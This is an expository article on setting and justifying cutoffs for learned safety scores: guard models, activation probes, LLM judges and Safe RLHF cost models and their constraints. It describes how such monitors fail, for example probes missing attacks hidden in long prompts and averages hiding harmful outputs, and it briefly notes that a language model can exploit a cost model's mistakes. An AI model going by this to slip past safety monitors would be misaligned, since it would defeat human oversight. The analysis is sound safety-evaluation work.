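# Setting defensible harm cutoffs on uncalibrated learned safety scores

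## What a learned safety score is and what its numbers mean

A learned safety score is a number that a trained model assigns to text to indicate how harmful the text is. The text is usually a person's prompt to an AI system or the system's response. Companies that run large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chatbots, compute these scores on live traffic. When a score reaches or exceeds a cutoff, which many papers call a threshold, they block the text or pass it to a human reviewer or a slower, more thorough model. Text that scores below the cutoff goes through. Developers also use the scores during training to push a model away from harmful answers.

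*Undercurrent* (2026), which presents software for running small classifiers inside a working LLM, gives an example with a cutoff of 0.5. A message thanking someone for a recipe scored 0.025, and the LLM answered it. An insult scored 0.991, and the software stopped the LLM after one token (a word or word fragment). Those cases are easy, but text that scores 0.4 or 0.6 is harder because the outcome depends on the choice of 0.5, and it is not obvious what 0.5 means. Blood pressure is measured in millimetres of mercury, and decades of records link its values to what later happened to patients. A safety score usually has no unit and no such record, so whoever sets the cutoff has to justify it with evidence other than the score itself.

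### Four kinds of scorer

A scorer is whatever produces the number. Four kinds are in common use: cost models, guard models, activation probes and LLM judges.

A cost model is a language model that a developer has rebuilt to return one number instead of text. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) took LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, and replaced its last layer with a new one that has a single output. The rebuilt model takes a prompt and a response, and its output can be any number, positive or negative. For the training data, paid annotators marked which of two responses to a prompt was more harmful and labelled each response safe or unsafe against a list of 14 kinds of harm. Training uses the labels to set the boundary between safe and unsafe at zero. The model is called a cost model because it scores the answers of a second model while a developer trains that second model to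 be helpful, and the training has to keep the cost under a limit.

Guard models keep their ability to write text, but their training narrows it to one job, classifying prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. At Meta, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, trained such a model to begin every output with the token "safe" or "unsafe". An LLM computes a raw value, a logit, for each token it might write next, and converts the logits into probabilities. That gives a way to get a number out of a model built to give a verdict. If u is the logit of "unsafe" and s the logit of "safe", the score is

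e^u / (e^u + e^s),

the probability of "unsafe" once every other token has dropped out of the calculation. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, use this formula and flag text when the result reaches a cutoff that the operator can change with each request; their presets are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. As *TWGuard* (2026) points out, guard models emit a word under a fixed decision rule, so anyone who wants a continuous score has to reconstruct it from the token probabilities. Some models make that awkward. Qwen3Guard writes a line of structured text that opens with "Safety:", so its first token carries no verdict, and Wang and Li conclude that nobody can tune it continuously. That seems too strong, since an operator who holds the model's weights could read the probabilities at the later position where the verdict word falls.

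An activation probe computes a score from an LLM's activations, the long list of numbers the LLM produces for each token at every layer. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) averages the activations at one layer over the last eight tokens of a prompt. The result is a list x of between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers, depending on the model. To get the score, w·x + b, the probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds an offset b. Fitting the weights took 450 labelled prompts. Probes add little computation because the LLM computes its activations anyway.

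A probe's score on a long text can reflect how harmful the text is on average or how harmful its worst passage is, depending on how the probe combines its readings. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind the probes that monitor Google's Gemini models for attempted cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks that the team had hidden in very long prompts, because the harmless text far outweighed the harmful part. Another linear probe, which took the highest point of a running average, missed under 2% of them but flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts, compared with 0.5% for the averaging probe.

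The last kind, the LLM judge, is a general-purpose LLM with written instructions to grade text against a rubric, say from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severely harmful). Often it is instructed to give only a verdict. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, had judges accept or reject text under three versions of the instructions, from a short directive to one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Kramár and colleagues also had Gemini models write a verdict, which software then extracted, so there was no cutoff to set. Where a judge does give grades, the coarse scale leaves few places to put a cutoff. Inan and colleagues had the same difficulty with a different kind of scorer, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, which returned whole numbers from 0 to 6. They tried all six possible cutoffs and kept the best. Sometimes the probability of a judge's first token can provide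 a finer score. *ShieldGemma* (2024), which presents a family of guard models from Google, used this method to score text with OpenAI's GPT-4 for comparison.

### From a cutoff to error rates

To measure the effect of a cutoff, a team needs a set of items labelled harmful or harmless by some means other than the score. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful items that the system flags. Medicine calls it sensitivity, and machine-learning papers often call it recall. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the system flags, which equals one minus specificity, in medical terms. Each cutoff yields one pair of rates, called its operating point, and raising the cutoff never increases either rate. The labelled items that a team uses to choose a cutoff form its threshold-setting sample. The team has to keep these items out of the scorer's training data, because a scorer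 performs better on text it was trained on than on new text.

Both rates depend on what is in the sample. Tsatsos tested probes for four models at their default cutoff of zero, where the fitted classifier puts the chance of "unsafe" at one half. The probes flagged 59% to 81% of toxic prompts from OR-Bench, a public benchmark. They flagged 0% to 3% of ordinary instructions, such as a request for tips on staying healthy, but 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous. The false-positive rate at the same cutoff was therefore close to zero or around a third, depending on which harmless prompts were counted, so a quoted rate means little without a description of the prompts used to measure it.

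Prevalence, the share of harmful items in the material, largely determines what fraction of flags are correct, though it doesn't affect the two rates themselves. An invented example shows how much that fraction can vary with prevalence.

Suppose a system writes 10,000 responses and 200 of them are harmful, a prevalence of 2%. Scores in each group follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation 1, but the mean is 0 for harmless responses and 2 for harmful ones. Harmful responses tend to score higher, but the two distributions overlap, so no cutoff separates the groups completely.

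A cutoff of 1.0 is one standard deviation below the mean of the harmful scores. In a normal distribution, 84.1% of values lie above that point, so the system catches about 168 of the 200 harmful responses. The cutoff is also one standard deviation above the mean of the harmless scores. In a normal distribution, 15.9% of values lie above that point, so the system wrongly flags about 1,555 of the 9,800 harmless responses.

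| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score 1.0 or more) | 168 | 1,555 | 1,723 |
| Passed | 32 | 8,245 | 8,277 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,723 flags, 168 are correct, or roughly one in ten. This share is called precision in machine learning and positive predictive value in medicine. About nine of every ten people whose response the system blocks have therefore asked for nothing harmful, even though the true-positive rate is 84% and the false-positive rate is 16%. This happens because there are 49 harmless responses for every harmful one, so flagging even a modest share of the harmless ones produces far more false flags than correct ones. If 20 responses in 10,000 were harmful instead of 200, about one in a hundred flags from the same scorer at the same cutoff would be correct. On a test set that is half harmful and half harmless, as many benchmarks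 roughly are, 84% of flags would be correct.

### Good ranking and a good cutoff

To judge a scorer before a cutoff has been chosen, researchers usually use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible cutoff. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A scorer that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

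AUROC is the chance that a randomly drawn harmful response scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one. In the example, the harmful score minus the harmless score is normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation √2, so the chance that it is positive is Φ(2/√2) = Φ(1.414), or about 0.921, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Tsatsos gives the general form, Φ(d′/√2), where d′ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. The invented scorer is about as good as real ones; the four probes in that study reached AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931 on XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share the same alarming words.

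AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A rescaling that keeps every larger score larger doesn't change any comparison between a harmful and a harmless item, so AUROC stays the same. But a cutoff chosen on the old scale may flag different items on the new one. The table takes five responses and rescales their scores in two ways. The first is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−score), which maps any number to between 0 and 1 and which Kramár and colleagues apply to their probes. The second multiplies each score by 3 and adds 5.

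| Response | Label | Original score | Logistic | 3 × score + 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmless | −1.0 | 0.27 | 2.0 |
| B | harmless | 0.2 | 0.55 | 5.6 |
| C | harmful | 0.8 | 0.69 | 7.4 |
| D | harmless | 1.3 | 0.79 | 8.9 |
| E | harmful | 2.5 | 0.92 | 12.5 |
| AUROC | | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Flagged at a cutoff of 1.0 | | D, E | none | all five |
| Cutoff with the original effect | | 1.0 | 0.73 | 8.0 |

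Every scale ranks the harmful response as more harmful in five of the six possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless response. The exception is C, which is ranked as less harmful than D. A cutoff of 1.0 flags two responses on the original scale, none on the second and all of them on the third. Someone who knows the conversion between scales can convert the cutoff too, as the bottom row shows. No known formula converts scores between two separately trained scorers, and the two will not rank every item in the same order.

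Ordinary software settings can cause changes of this kind. *ShieldGemma* computes its score from the log-likelihoods of "Yes" and "No" as answers to whether a text breaks a rule, each divided by a temperature T. In the published results, T is 1 and the formula's other setting is zero. With those settings, a text scores 0.88 if the log-likelihood of "Yes" is 2 higher than that of "No". Raising T to 2 and leaving the other setting at zero lowers the score to 0.73. The order of the texts stays the same, but a cutoff of 0.8 that blocked this text now lets it through. Some developers tie cutoffs to a particular model for the same reason. In *PGuard* (2026), a guard system for text and images, each trained model has its own cutoffs, which differ between prompts and responses and between text alone and text with images.

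A high AUROC is therefore no evidence for any particular cutoff. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested activation probes that separated broad collections of harmful and harmless requests well. It set each probe's cutoff at the fifth percentile of the scores of 100 harmful requests, so that about 95 of them scored above it, and then applied the same cutoff to 70 harmful and 70 harmless requests on the same topics. For one Llama model, the cutoff blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests. This is partly because some topics score higher than others. Suppose a harmful request about locks scores 3 and a harmless one scores 2, while a harmful request about poisons scores 6 and a harmless one scores 5. Each harmful request outscores the harmless one on its topic, but any cutoff low enough to block the harmful request about locks also blocks the harmless request about poisons.

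### A number between 0 and 1 is not yet a probability

A score between 0 and 1 can be read as a probability, with 0.7 meaning a 70% chance of harm, only if the scores are calibrated. This means that among all items scored p, a fraction p are harmful. Neither the logistic function nor the token formula guarantees this. In the invented example, the logistic function turns a raw score of 1.0 into 0.73. But the two bell curves are equally high at 1.0, so harmful and harmless responses appear near that score in the same proportion as in the whole batch, 200 to 9,800, which makes the true chance of harm there 2%.

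A guard model's token probability can be wrong in a similar way, because the model learns from a particular mixture of cases. Inan and colleagues collected 13,997 prompts for Llama Guard, of which 6,769 (48%) were harmful. Even if a model learned perfect probabilities for that mixture, they would be too high for traffic where 2% of prompts are harmful.

Combining categories adds a further distortion. Many scorers return separate scores for categories such as hate and violence, and both Inan and colleagues and *ShieldGemma* take the highest as the overall score in some of their tests. Suppose the category scores are true probabilities, 0.4 for hate and 0.4 for violence. The highest is 0.4, but if the two are independent, the chance that the text contains at least one of them is 0.64. In the guide to its moderation service, OpenAI describes the category scores as the model's "confidence", advises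 developers to treat them as signals for their own policy, and warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the model. Converting raw scores into calibrated probabilities is possible but requires labelled data from the traffic in question.

### Two questions inside one cutoff

Even a calibrated probability of harm would not measure how severe the harm is. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for developers who use Gemini, compares the sentences "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might be more likely to count as unsafe, but a reader might find the second more severe. The filters in that guide block on probability alone. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, for business customers, describes separate probability and severity scores for each category. In one sample output, a blocked response has a probability score of 0.95 for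 dangerous content but a severity score of only 0.43. Microsoft grades severity on four levels, from safe to high. Most scorers return a single number, so a text that is clearly a mild insult can get the same score as one that could be a bomb recipe but is probably a chemistry lesson.

A cutoff on such a score settles two questions at once. The first is how bad a response must be to count as harmful. People can answer this by reading the responses without seeing any scores, and their answer determines which 200 of the 10,000 responses qualify. The second is how many missed harmful responses and how many false alarms are acceptable under that definition, which depends on how serious the consequences of each error are.

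In the example, raising the cutoff from 1.0 to 2.0 cuts false alarms from 1,555 to 223 but increases missed harmful responses from 32 to 100. An operator who finds false alarms burdensome may reasonably accept that. A decision to tolerate milder content doesn't justify the same change, because the 68 additional harmful responses that get through are the ones the scorer placed between 1.0 and 2.0, which need not be the mildest.

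## What zero and the cost limit mean in a learned cost model

Cost models look like an exception to the rule that a safety score has no natural cutoff. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer trains a language model to write responses that score well with a second model, which has learned its scoring from people's choices. Dai and colleagues built their cost model for Safe RLHF, a method that uses a reward model to score helpfulness and a cost model to score harm. A response counts as harmful if its cost score is above zero and safe otherwise. Later papers adopted both the method and this cutoff.

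Safe RLHF also limits the average cost of the responses the language model writes during training. The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two. Zero has some basis because human labels determine where it falls, but that basis is narrower than its wide use suggests. Dai and colleagues give no basis for −3.

### Comparisons fix only the differences between scores

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, links annotators' choices of the more harmful of two responses to scores. If C(A) and C(B) are the costs of responses A and B, the probability that an annotator picks A as more harmful is

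P(A over B) = σ(C(A) − C(B)), where σ is the logistic function.

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores −1, so the model predicts A with 95% probability. Adding 100 to both scores gives 102 and 99, and the prediction is still 95%. Zero lies between the original scores but far below the new ones, and no number of comparisons can show which scale is right. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that if a chain of comparisons connects all the responses to one prompt and exact scores exist, those scores are unique up to an added constant.

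Annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so the constant can differ between prompts. A cost model could add 5 to every response to a chemistry question and subtract 5 from every response to a request for a poem without changing any predicted choice. In practice one network scores all prompts, so it can't shift each prompt's scores freely, but the comparisons do nothing to keep the constant the same across prompts.

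Sometimes no set of scores matches the annotators' preference rates exactly, and then even the ranking can be wrong. Xing gives an example about rewards that also applies to harm. Suppose response A is the most harmful, then B, then C, but the harm in A is hard to notice. Annotators judge A more harmful than B 60% of the time, A more harmful than C 60% of the time, and B more harmful than C 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair, but if the three pairs appear equally often in the data, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores rank B as more harmful than A, because annotators chose B over C so often. The fitted scores therefore depend on which pairs annotators see and how often. Xing found inconsistencies of this kind, larger than chance would produce, in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers.

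### How labels put zero in its place

The safe/unsafe labels fix the level. Dai and colleagues write a label as s, which is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. With y_w for the more harmful response of a pair and y_l for the less harmful one, the quantity that training minimises is

L = −E[log σ(C(y_w) − C(y_l))] − E[log σ(s_w · C(y_w)) + log σ(s_l · C(y_l))],

where E is the average over all pairs in the training data. The first part is the comparison loss, which ignores the level of the scores. The second part depends on it. A harmful response that scores 2 adds −log σ(2), or 0.13, to the loss, while the same response at −2 would add 2.13. For harmless responses it is the other way round. Adding 100 to every score would now be very costly, because all the harmless responses would end up on the wrong side of zero.

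Dai and colleagues show that the label terms are also comparisons, made against an imagined response y₀ that lies on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of 0. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that an annotator finds a response y more harmful than y₀ is σ(C(y) − 0) = σ(C(y)). A "harmful" label then counts as judging y more harmful than y₀, and a "harmless" label as judging it less harmful. Putting these outcomes into the comparison loss gives the label terms above.

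The advantage is that nobody has to write y₀ or know its content, but no annotator ever confirmed that any response was borderline. Training infers the boundary from labels on either side of it and gives it the same score for every prompt. A borderline answer about medicines and a borderline insult should therefore both score 0, although no annotator compared the two.

### What the position of zero depends on

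Under the labelling rule, a response is safe only if it poses no risk in any of the 14 categories. These include terrorism, child abuse and self-harm, but also lying, adult content and "Controversial Topics, Politics". An inflammatory remark about an election and a plan for an attack therefore both belong above zero. A developer whose product allows political argument would have to relabel the responses and train a new cost model, on which zero would mark a different boundary between safe and unsafe.

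Zero also depends on the people who apply the rule. A contractor found about 200 candidates, of whom 70 passed a test that required 90% agreement with the researchers' answers. The researchers later checked at least a tenth of each batch of labels and accepted the batch if they agreed with 90% of what they checked. Both checks tie zero to the researchers' reading of the 14 categories. The annotators agreed with one another on safety only 66.53% of the time, so other annotators might well have put the boundary elsewhere.

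The position of zero also depends on the mix of training examples. Taken alone, the label terms are an ordinary logistic regression, which places zero where half of similar responses in the training data are labeled harmful. If the data included more harmful responses of an ambiguous kind, responses of that kind would score higher. Statisticians can correct for a known change in the overall share of harmful examples, but in Safe RLHF the kinds of example also changed between rounds. In each round, annotators labeled responses written by the newest version of the language model. From the second round, researchers added prompts designed to draw harmful answers out of that version.

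### From every response to the average response

Dai and colleagues start with a constraint on each individual response. The language model should maximize average reward while keeping C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y it writes. If the cost model were perfect, a language model that met this constraint would never write a harmful response.

Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce a condition on every possible response, so they replace it with one on the average:

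E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0.

The average cost must not exceed the limit, −d, so setting d to 3 gives a limit of −3. The paper describes d as a way to control the probability of harmful responses.

The training software enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which works as a price on harm. In effect, the language model trains to increase its reward minus λ times its cost. After each step the software compares a running average of the cost with the limit and changes the price:

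ln λ(new) = ln λ + α · λ · (average cost + d).

The second round started with λ at 0.5 and a step size α of 0.04. An average cost of 1 would exceed the limit of −3 by 4 and raise λ to 0.54. An average cost of −5 would be 2 below the limit and lower λ to 0.48. The penalty on harm therefore grows while the average cost is above the limit and shrinks while it is below.

Because λ adjusts, the developer doesn't have to choose a fixed weight for harm. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme ones sacrificed either helpfulness or safety, and the moderate ones still did worse than the adjustable weight. But λ only moves the average cost towards the limit, so the developer still has to decide how much harm to accept by choosing that limit.

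### The missing reason for −3

Each round had its own cost model, trained on new data. From the second round, the training loss also included a penalty on the squared scores, which shrinks the scores towards zero. The last two columns show how often each cost model was right on test data.

| Round | Limit on average cost | Weight of the shrinkage penalty | Correct on comparisons | Correct on safe/unsafe labels |
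|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 74.47% | 95.62% |
| 2 | −3 | 0.01 | 76.07% | 84.54% |
| 3 | −3 | 0.01 | 74.17% | 85.88% |

The limits appear in a list of training settings, without an explanation or a comparison with other values. One possible reason for −3 is that it leaves a margin of safety. By the Bradley–Terry formula, an annotator would pick the boundary response as more harmful than a response at −3 about 95% of the time. But the 95% figure is right only if the cost model predicts annotators' choices accurately, and it describes one response at −3, while the limit applies to an average.

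The meaning of −3 also depends on the penalty. If we ignore the comparison terms and consider a kind of response that annotators always label safe, then without the penalty a lower score always reduces the loss, so the score has no minimum. With the penalty at 0.01, the loss is lowest at a score of around −3 (−2.8 or −3.4, depending on whether the software averages or adds the two label terms of each pair). In this simplified case, an average of −3 would be about as strict as a limit could be with the penalty, but might be easy to reach without it. The comparison terms spread real scores further apart, so the calculation can't show how strict the limit actually was, but it does show that −3 on one cost model need not match −3 on another.

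The accuracy figures are also inconclusive. In the third round, about one response in seven fell on the wrong side of zero. Dai and colleagues don't report how many of these were harmful responses scored as safe and how many were safe responses scored as harmful, so the true-positive and false-positive rates at zero are unknown. The drop in accuracy from 96% to about 85% after the first round coincided with harder prompts, a different language model and the new penalty, and any of these might explain it.

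The best evidence for Safe RLHF comes from human annotators, whose labels measure harm without the cost model. They labelled 53.08% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful, and 2.45% after three rounds. This large improvement supports the training procedure as a whole, though the same labelling team supplied both the training labels and the final count. It can't show that a cost limit of −3 is better than −1 or −6, because each round used a single limit and changed several other things at the same time.

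### An average hides the share of harmful responses

Suppose 10% of a model's responses score +9 and 90% score −1. The average is 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, so the model meets a limit of 0 even though one response in ten is harmful by a wide margin. If 99% of responses score +0.1 and 1% score −9.9, the average is again 0, even though nearly every response is on the harmful side of zero.

A stricter limit, such as an average cost of −3, can still allow most responses to be harmful. If a cost model's lowest score is −12, a quarter of responses could score −12 and the rest just above zero, giving an average of almost exactly −3. The share of harmful responses could then be close to 75%. In general, if no score is below −B, a limit of −3 guarantees only that the share of responses scoring above zero is less than 1 − 3/B, and this bound weakens as B increases.

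Rescaling the scores can also change their average without changing any verdict. Cubing them preserves their order and signs. In the first example, cubing turns +9 into 729 and leaves −1 unchanged, which raises the average from 0 to 72, far over the limit.

Published results contain milder versions of the problem. In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) trained a model under a cost limit of 0 without reinforcement learning. Its average cost was −0.58, which they count as meeting the limit, but the spread was 16.70. If the costs were normally distributed with that standard deviation, about 49% of the responses would score above zero.

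In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied Safe RLHF to a small Llama model and got an average cost of −6.92, yet 23% of its responses scored above zero. They call this effect "safety compensation", because very safe responses offset unsafe ones in the average.

### Limiting each response

Peng and colleagues return to the condition on every response. Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization, replaces each cost C with max(C, 0) before averaging, so a response at −10 counts as 0 and can't offset a response at +5. In the example with 10% of responses at +9, the ordinary average is 0 but the rectified average is 0.9. The rectified average reaches 0 only when no response scores above 0.

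During training, the software splits each batch of responses by whether they score above zero. It trains the language model only to be more helpful on those that don't, and on a mixture of reward and cost for those that do. The weight on cost never falls, and it stops rising at a preset maximum. Peng and colleagues tested this method on a model whose average cost already met the limit, although nearly half of its responses scored above zero. Training with the ordinary average left the model about as unsafe as before, while training with the rectified average reduced the number of unsafe responses.

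On test prompts, the share of responses scored at or below zero rose from 90.58% with Safe RLHF to 96.08% with the new method for one starting model, Alpaca-7B, and from 76.74% to 91.46% for the small Llama model. About 4% of the Alpaca responses and 9% of the Llama responses therefore still broke a condition that was meant to hold for all of them. Peng and colleagues used the same released cost model for training and for this count, which favours any method that teaches a language model to exploit the cost model's mistakes. They also had GPT-4 judge responses, mostly to other prompts. It rated 72% of the new method's Alpaca responses as safe, compared with 51% for Safe RLHF. The improvement therefore also appears with a separate judge, though that judge still considered a sizeable share of the new method's responses unsafe.

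In Rectified Policy Optimization, Peng and colleagues assume a cutoff of zero "w.l.o.g." (without loss of generality). This is valid algebra, since a known cutoff can be subtracted from every score, but it provides no evidence that zero is the right cutoff. The choice matters more here than under an average limit because the method applies the cutoff to each response. If zero is too low, the method penalises harmless responses, and if it is too high, the method optimises some harmful responses purely for helpfulness.

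### High confidence about an average

A different worry about Safe RLHF is that the measured average comes from a sample, so the true average might exceed the limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with this in a method called HC-RLHF. They divide the prompts into two sets and train a candidate model on one of them, using a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its average cost. The candidate then writes responses to the other set, and a standard statistical formula gives an upper bound on the true average:

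upper bound = sample average + t · (standard deviation / √m),

where m is the number of responses and t comes from Student's t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve for averages of samples. If the bound is within the limit, the procedure returns the model. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. With the permitted chance of error set to 10%, the procedure should return a model that breaks the limit at most 10% of the time, as long as the sample is large enough for the formula and users' prompts resemble the test prompts. In 30 trials with a limit of 0, it never returned a model that broke it.

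The guarantee still applies to the average cost. Suppose 4,000 test responses have an average cost of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 10. The upper bound on the average is −0.5 + 1.28 × 10/√4,000, or about −0.3, so the model passes. If the costs follow a bell curve, 48% of the responses score above zero.

The zero in HC-RLHF has a more basic problem. Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model on comparisons alone. They leave out the label terms, which they regard as an artificial way of driving harmful and harmless scores apart, but those terms were what tied zero to a judgement of harm. Without them, adding a constant to every cost does not change the comparison loss, but it can change whether a language model passes the test. In practice, the constant depends on some aspect of training, such as the network's starting weights, and has no connection to what annotators consider harmful.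 Even so, Chittepu and colleagues mark zero in their charts as the point beyond which responses are harmful.

They also ran one trial at each of five limits, 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. This is a fair test of whether a method can meet a given limit. They give no reason to choose any one of the five, and it is hard to see what the reason could be when zero is unanchored.

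### Replacing the comparisons with labels

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) instead drops the comparisons and keeps the labels. Its cost model is a classifier trained on 2,500 prompts and responses, each labelled safe or unsafe. It returns a number between 0 and 1, and 0.5 is the line between safe and unsafe.

They argue against comparisons because these can push a safe response's cost above zero. They imagine a very safe response with a cost of −0.9 and a second response that is also safe but consistently ranked as more harmful. The comparisons raise the second response's cost, and its "safe" label lowers it. Five responses to a prompt form ten pairs, so they count two comparisons for every label, and the second response's best-fitting cost is about +0.1.

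The count doesn't match the loss that Dai and colleagues published, which includes the labels of both responses in every pair. Under that loss, the second response has one label term for each comparison, and its best score is −0.45, on the correct side of zero. The example therefore doesn't show that Safe RLHF's loss puts safe responses above zero. The comparisons do pull the score closer to zero than the response's label alone would, which is a good reason not to read the distance from zero as a measure of certainty.

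Pandit and colleagues also ran both cost models on 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model. The older cost model rated only 94 as safe, while theirs rated 786 as safe. Human reviewers confirmed about 91% of each model's safe ratings, which suggests that the older model's zero was far too strict for these prompts. For example, it scored a response as unsafe that only told a novelist that nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick. However, Peng and colleagues found that the released cost model rated 91% of Safe RLHF responses as safe, compared with 9.4% here. The prompts differed, but that seems too little to explain such a gap. The two teams may have used different versions of the model or read its scores differently.

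It is also unclear whether labels alone make a better training signal. Dai and colleagues tried a plain safety classifier as the cost signal and found that it reduced harm much less effectively than their combination of labels and comparisons. In the later study, human judges compared responses to 1,172 prompts. On harmlessness, they preferred the new method's response in 677 cases and Safe RLHF's in 455. But that study changed the training data, the cost model and the form of the constraint together, so the result can't be credited to the labels.

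As for the limit, the guarantee behind the word "certifiable" is again about an average. The method subtracts a fixed penalty λ times max(average cost − limit, 0) from the reward. It applies the maximum to the average, whereas Rectified Policy Optimization applies it to each response. Pandit and colleagues prove that the best model under this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R/ε, where R is the largest possible reward. (The proof treats rewards as never negative. If they can be as low as −R, λ has to be twice as large.)

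Restricting costs to between 0 and 1 makes an average more informative, because no response can have a large negative score that offsets a harmful one. If the average is at most 0.05, at most 10% of responses can score 0.5 or more, since a larger share would by itself push the average over 0.05. A limit of 0.5 on the average doesn't restrict that share at all, because every response could score exactly 0.5.

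The classifier's 0.5 cutoff has a clearer origin than a zero learned only from comparisons, but like Safe RLHF's zero, it depends on a labelling rule and a mix of training data. Under the rule used here, any response that could assist harm is labelled unsafe, whatever the user's purpose. Someone who accepts that rule has a reason to use the classifier, but not to prefer a cutoff of 0.5 to 0.3 or 0.7. That choice depends on how bad it is to miss an unsafe response compared with flagging a safe one.

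### Setting the price at run time, and limiting the whole distribution

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies a cost limit without retraining the language model. Its method, LARA, has the model write several candidate responses and selects the one with the highest reward − λ × cost. The average cost of the selected responses falls as λ rises, so a simple search on a small set of prompts can find the lowest λ that meets a given limit. For one Llama model, this λ was 0.6.

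This sets the penalty on harm only after someone has chosen the cost limit. The cost model again learned only from comparisons, so its zero isn't tied to any particular level of harm. When a separate judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated the selected responses for harm, its ratings hardly changed between no penalty, the chosen penalty and a much larger one. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models used in evaluation. They may be right, but it is also possible that meeting the limit had little effect on harm as measured by anything other than the cost model.

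RAD, another method from LARA's developers, published in 2026, constrains the whole distribution of costs because an average can miss rare but severe failures. It uses a dominance constraint. The simplest constraint of this type requires the share of responses above any given cost, whether 0 or +9, to be no larger than in a reference distribution.

If the reference is another language model's responses, scored by the same cost model, a constraint of this simple type also avoids the problem of the missing zero. Adding 100 to every cost, or rescaling the costs in any other way that preserves their order, changes both distributions in the same way. But the constraint only shows that the new model is no worse than the reference model. To conclude that the new model is safe enough, a developer also needs grounds for thinking that the reference model is safe enough, and those must come from people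 who have read its responses.

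## Drawing the line with an expert panel

Exam boards have the same problem with test scores. If a medical graduate answers 130 of 210 questions correctly, the number alone doesn't show whether they are ready to treat patients. Someone has to decide what "ready" means and then find the score that matches. Testing specialists call this standard setting, and a company could apply their procedures to a safety score.

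In *Setting Performance Standards*, a teaching module for testing specialists, Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004) describe how a panel of experts translates a policy decision about what is adequate into a position on the score scale. The panel isn't searching for an existing boundary. They quote the measurement theorist Michael Kane, who distinguishes the performance standard, which is the minimally adequate level of performance, from the passing score, which is a point on the scale. In a safety system, the performance standard is the definition of a harmful response and the passing score is the cutoff. The panel usually only recommends a passing score, and a board or licensing agency then accepts, changes or rejects it.

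### A medical licensing panel

The Medical Council of Canada's *Technical report on the 2025 standard-setting exercise for the MCCQE Part I* (2025) documents every step of setting the passing standard for an exam that doctors take at the end of medical school. More than 580 physicians volunteered for the panel. The Council chose 24, of whom 23 attended, and split them into two subpanels with a similar mix of regions, specialties, years of practice, gender and ethnic background. The subpanels worked in separate rooms so the Council could compare their results.

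Before the panel met, an adviser and two members of the Council's exam committee wrote a description of the borderline candidate, someone just good enough to enter supervised practice. The panellists discussed it until everyone was satisfied that they understood it the same way. Cizek and colleagues also recommend that a separate group write such descriptions in advance. They warn that a vague description gives panellists little to apply, while a long list of skills will misdescribe many candidates, because someone can reach the passing score while lacking several of them.

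Training took up the rest of the first day. Panellists answered 50 practice questions, reviewed their mistakes and rehearsed the judging procedure on the same questions.

On the second day they used the bookmark method. Each panellist received an electronic booklet of 210 questions, ordered from easiest to hardest according to exam data, and placed a marker where a borderline candidate would no longer have a 67% chance of answering correctly. The Rasch model, which puts candidates and questions on one scale, converts that marker into a pass mark. A candidate of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability σ(θ − β), the same form as in the Bradley–Terry model. The ability that gives a probability p is

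θ = β + ln(p / (1 − p)).

For p = 1/2, the required ability equals the question's difficulty. For p = 2/3, it is higher by ln 2, or 0.69. The Council uses p = 0.67, which adds 0.708, so a marker on a question of difficulty 0.03 sets a pass mark of 0.74.

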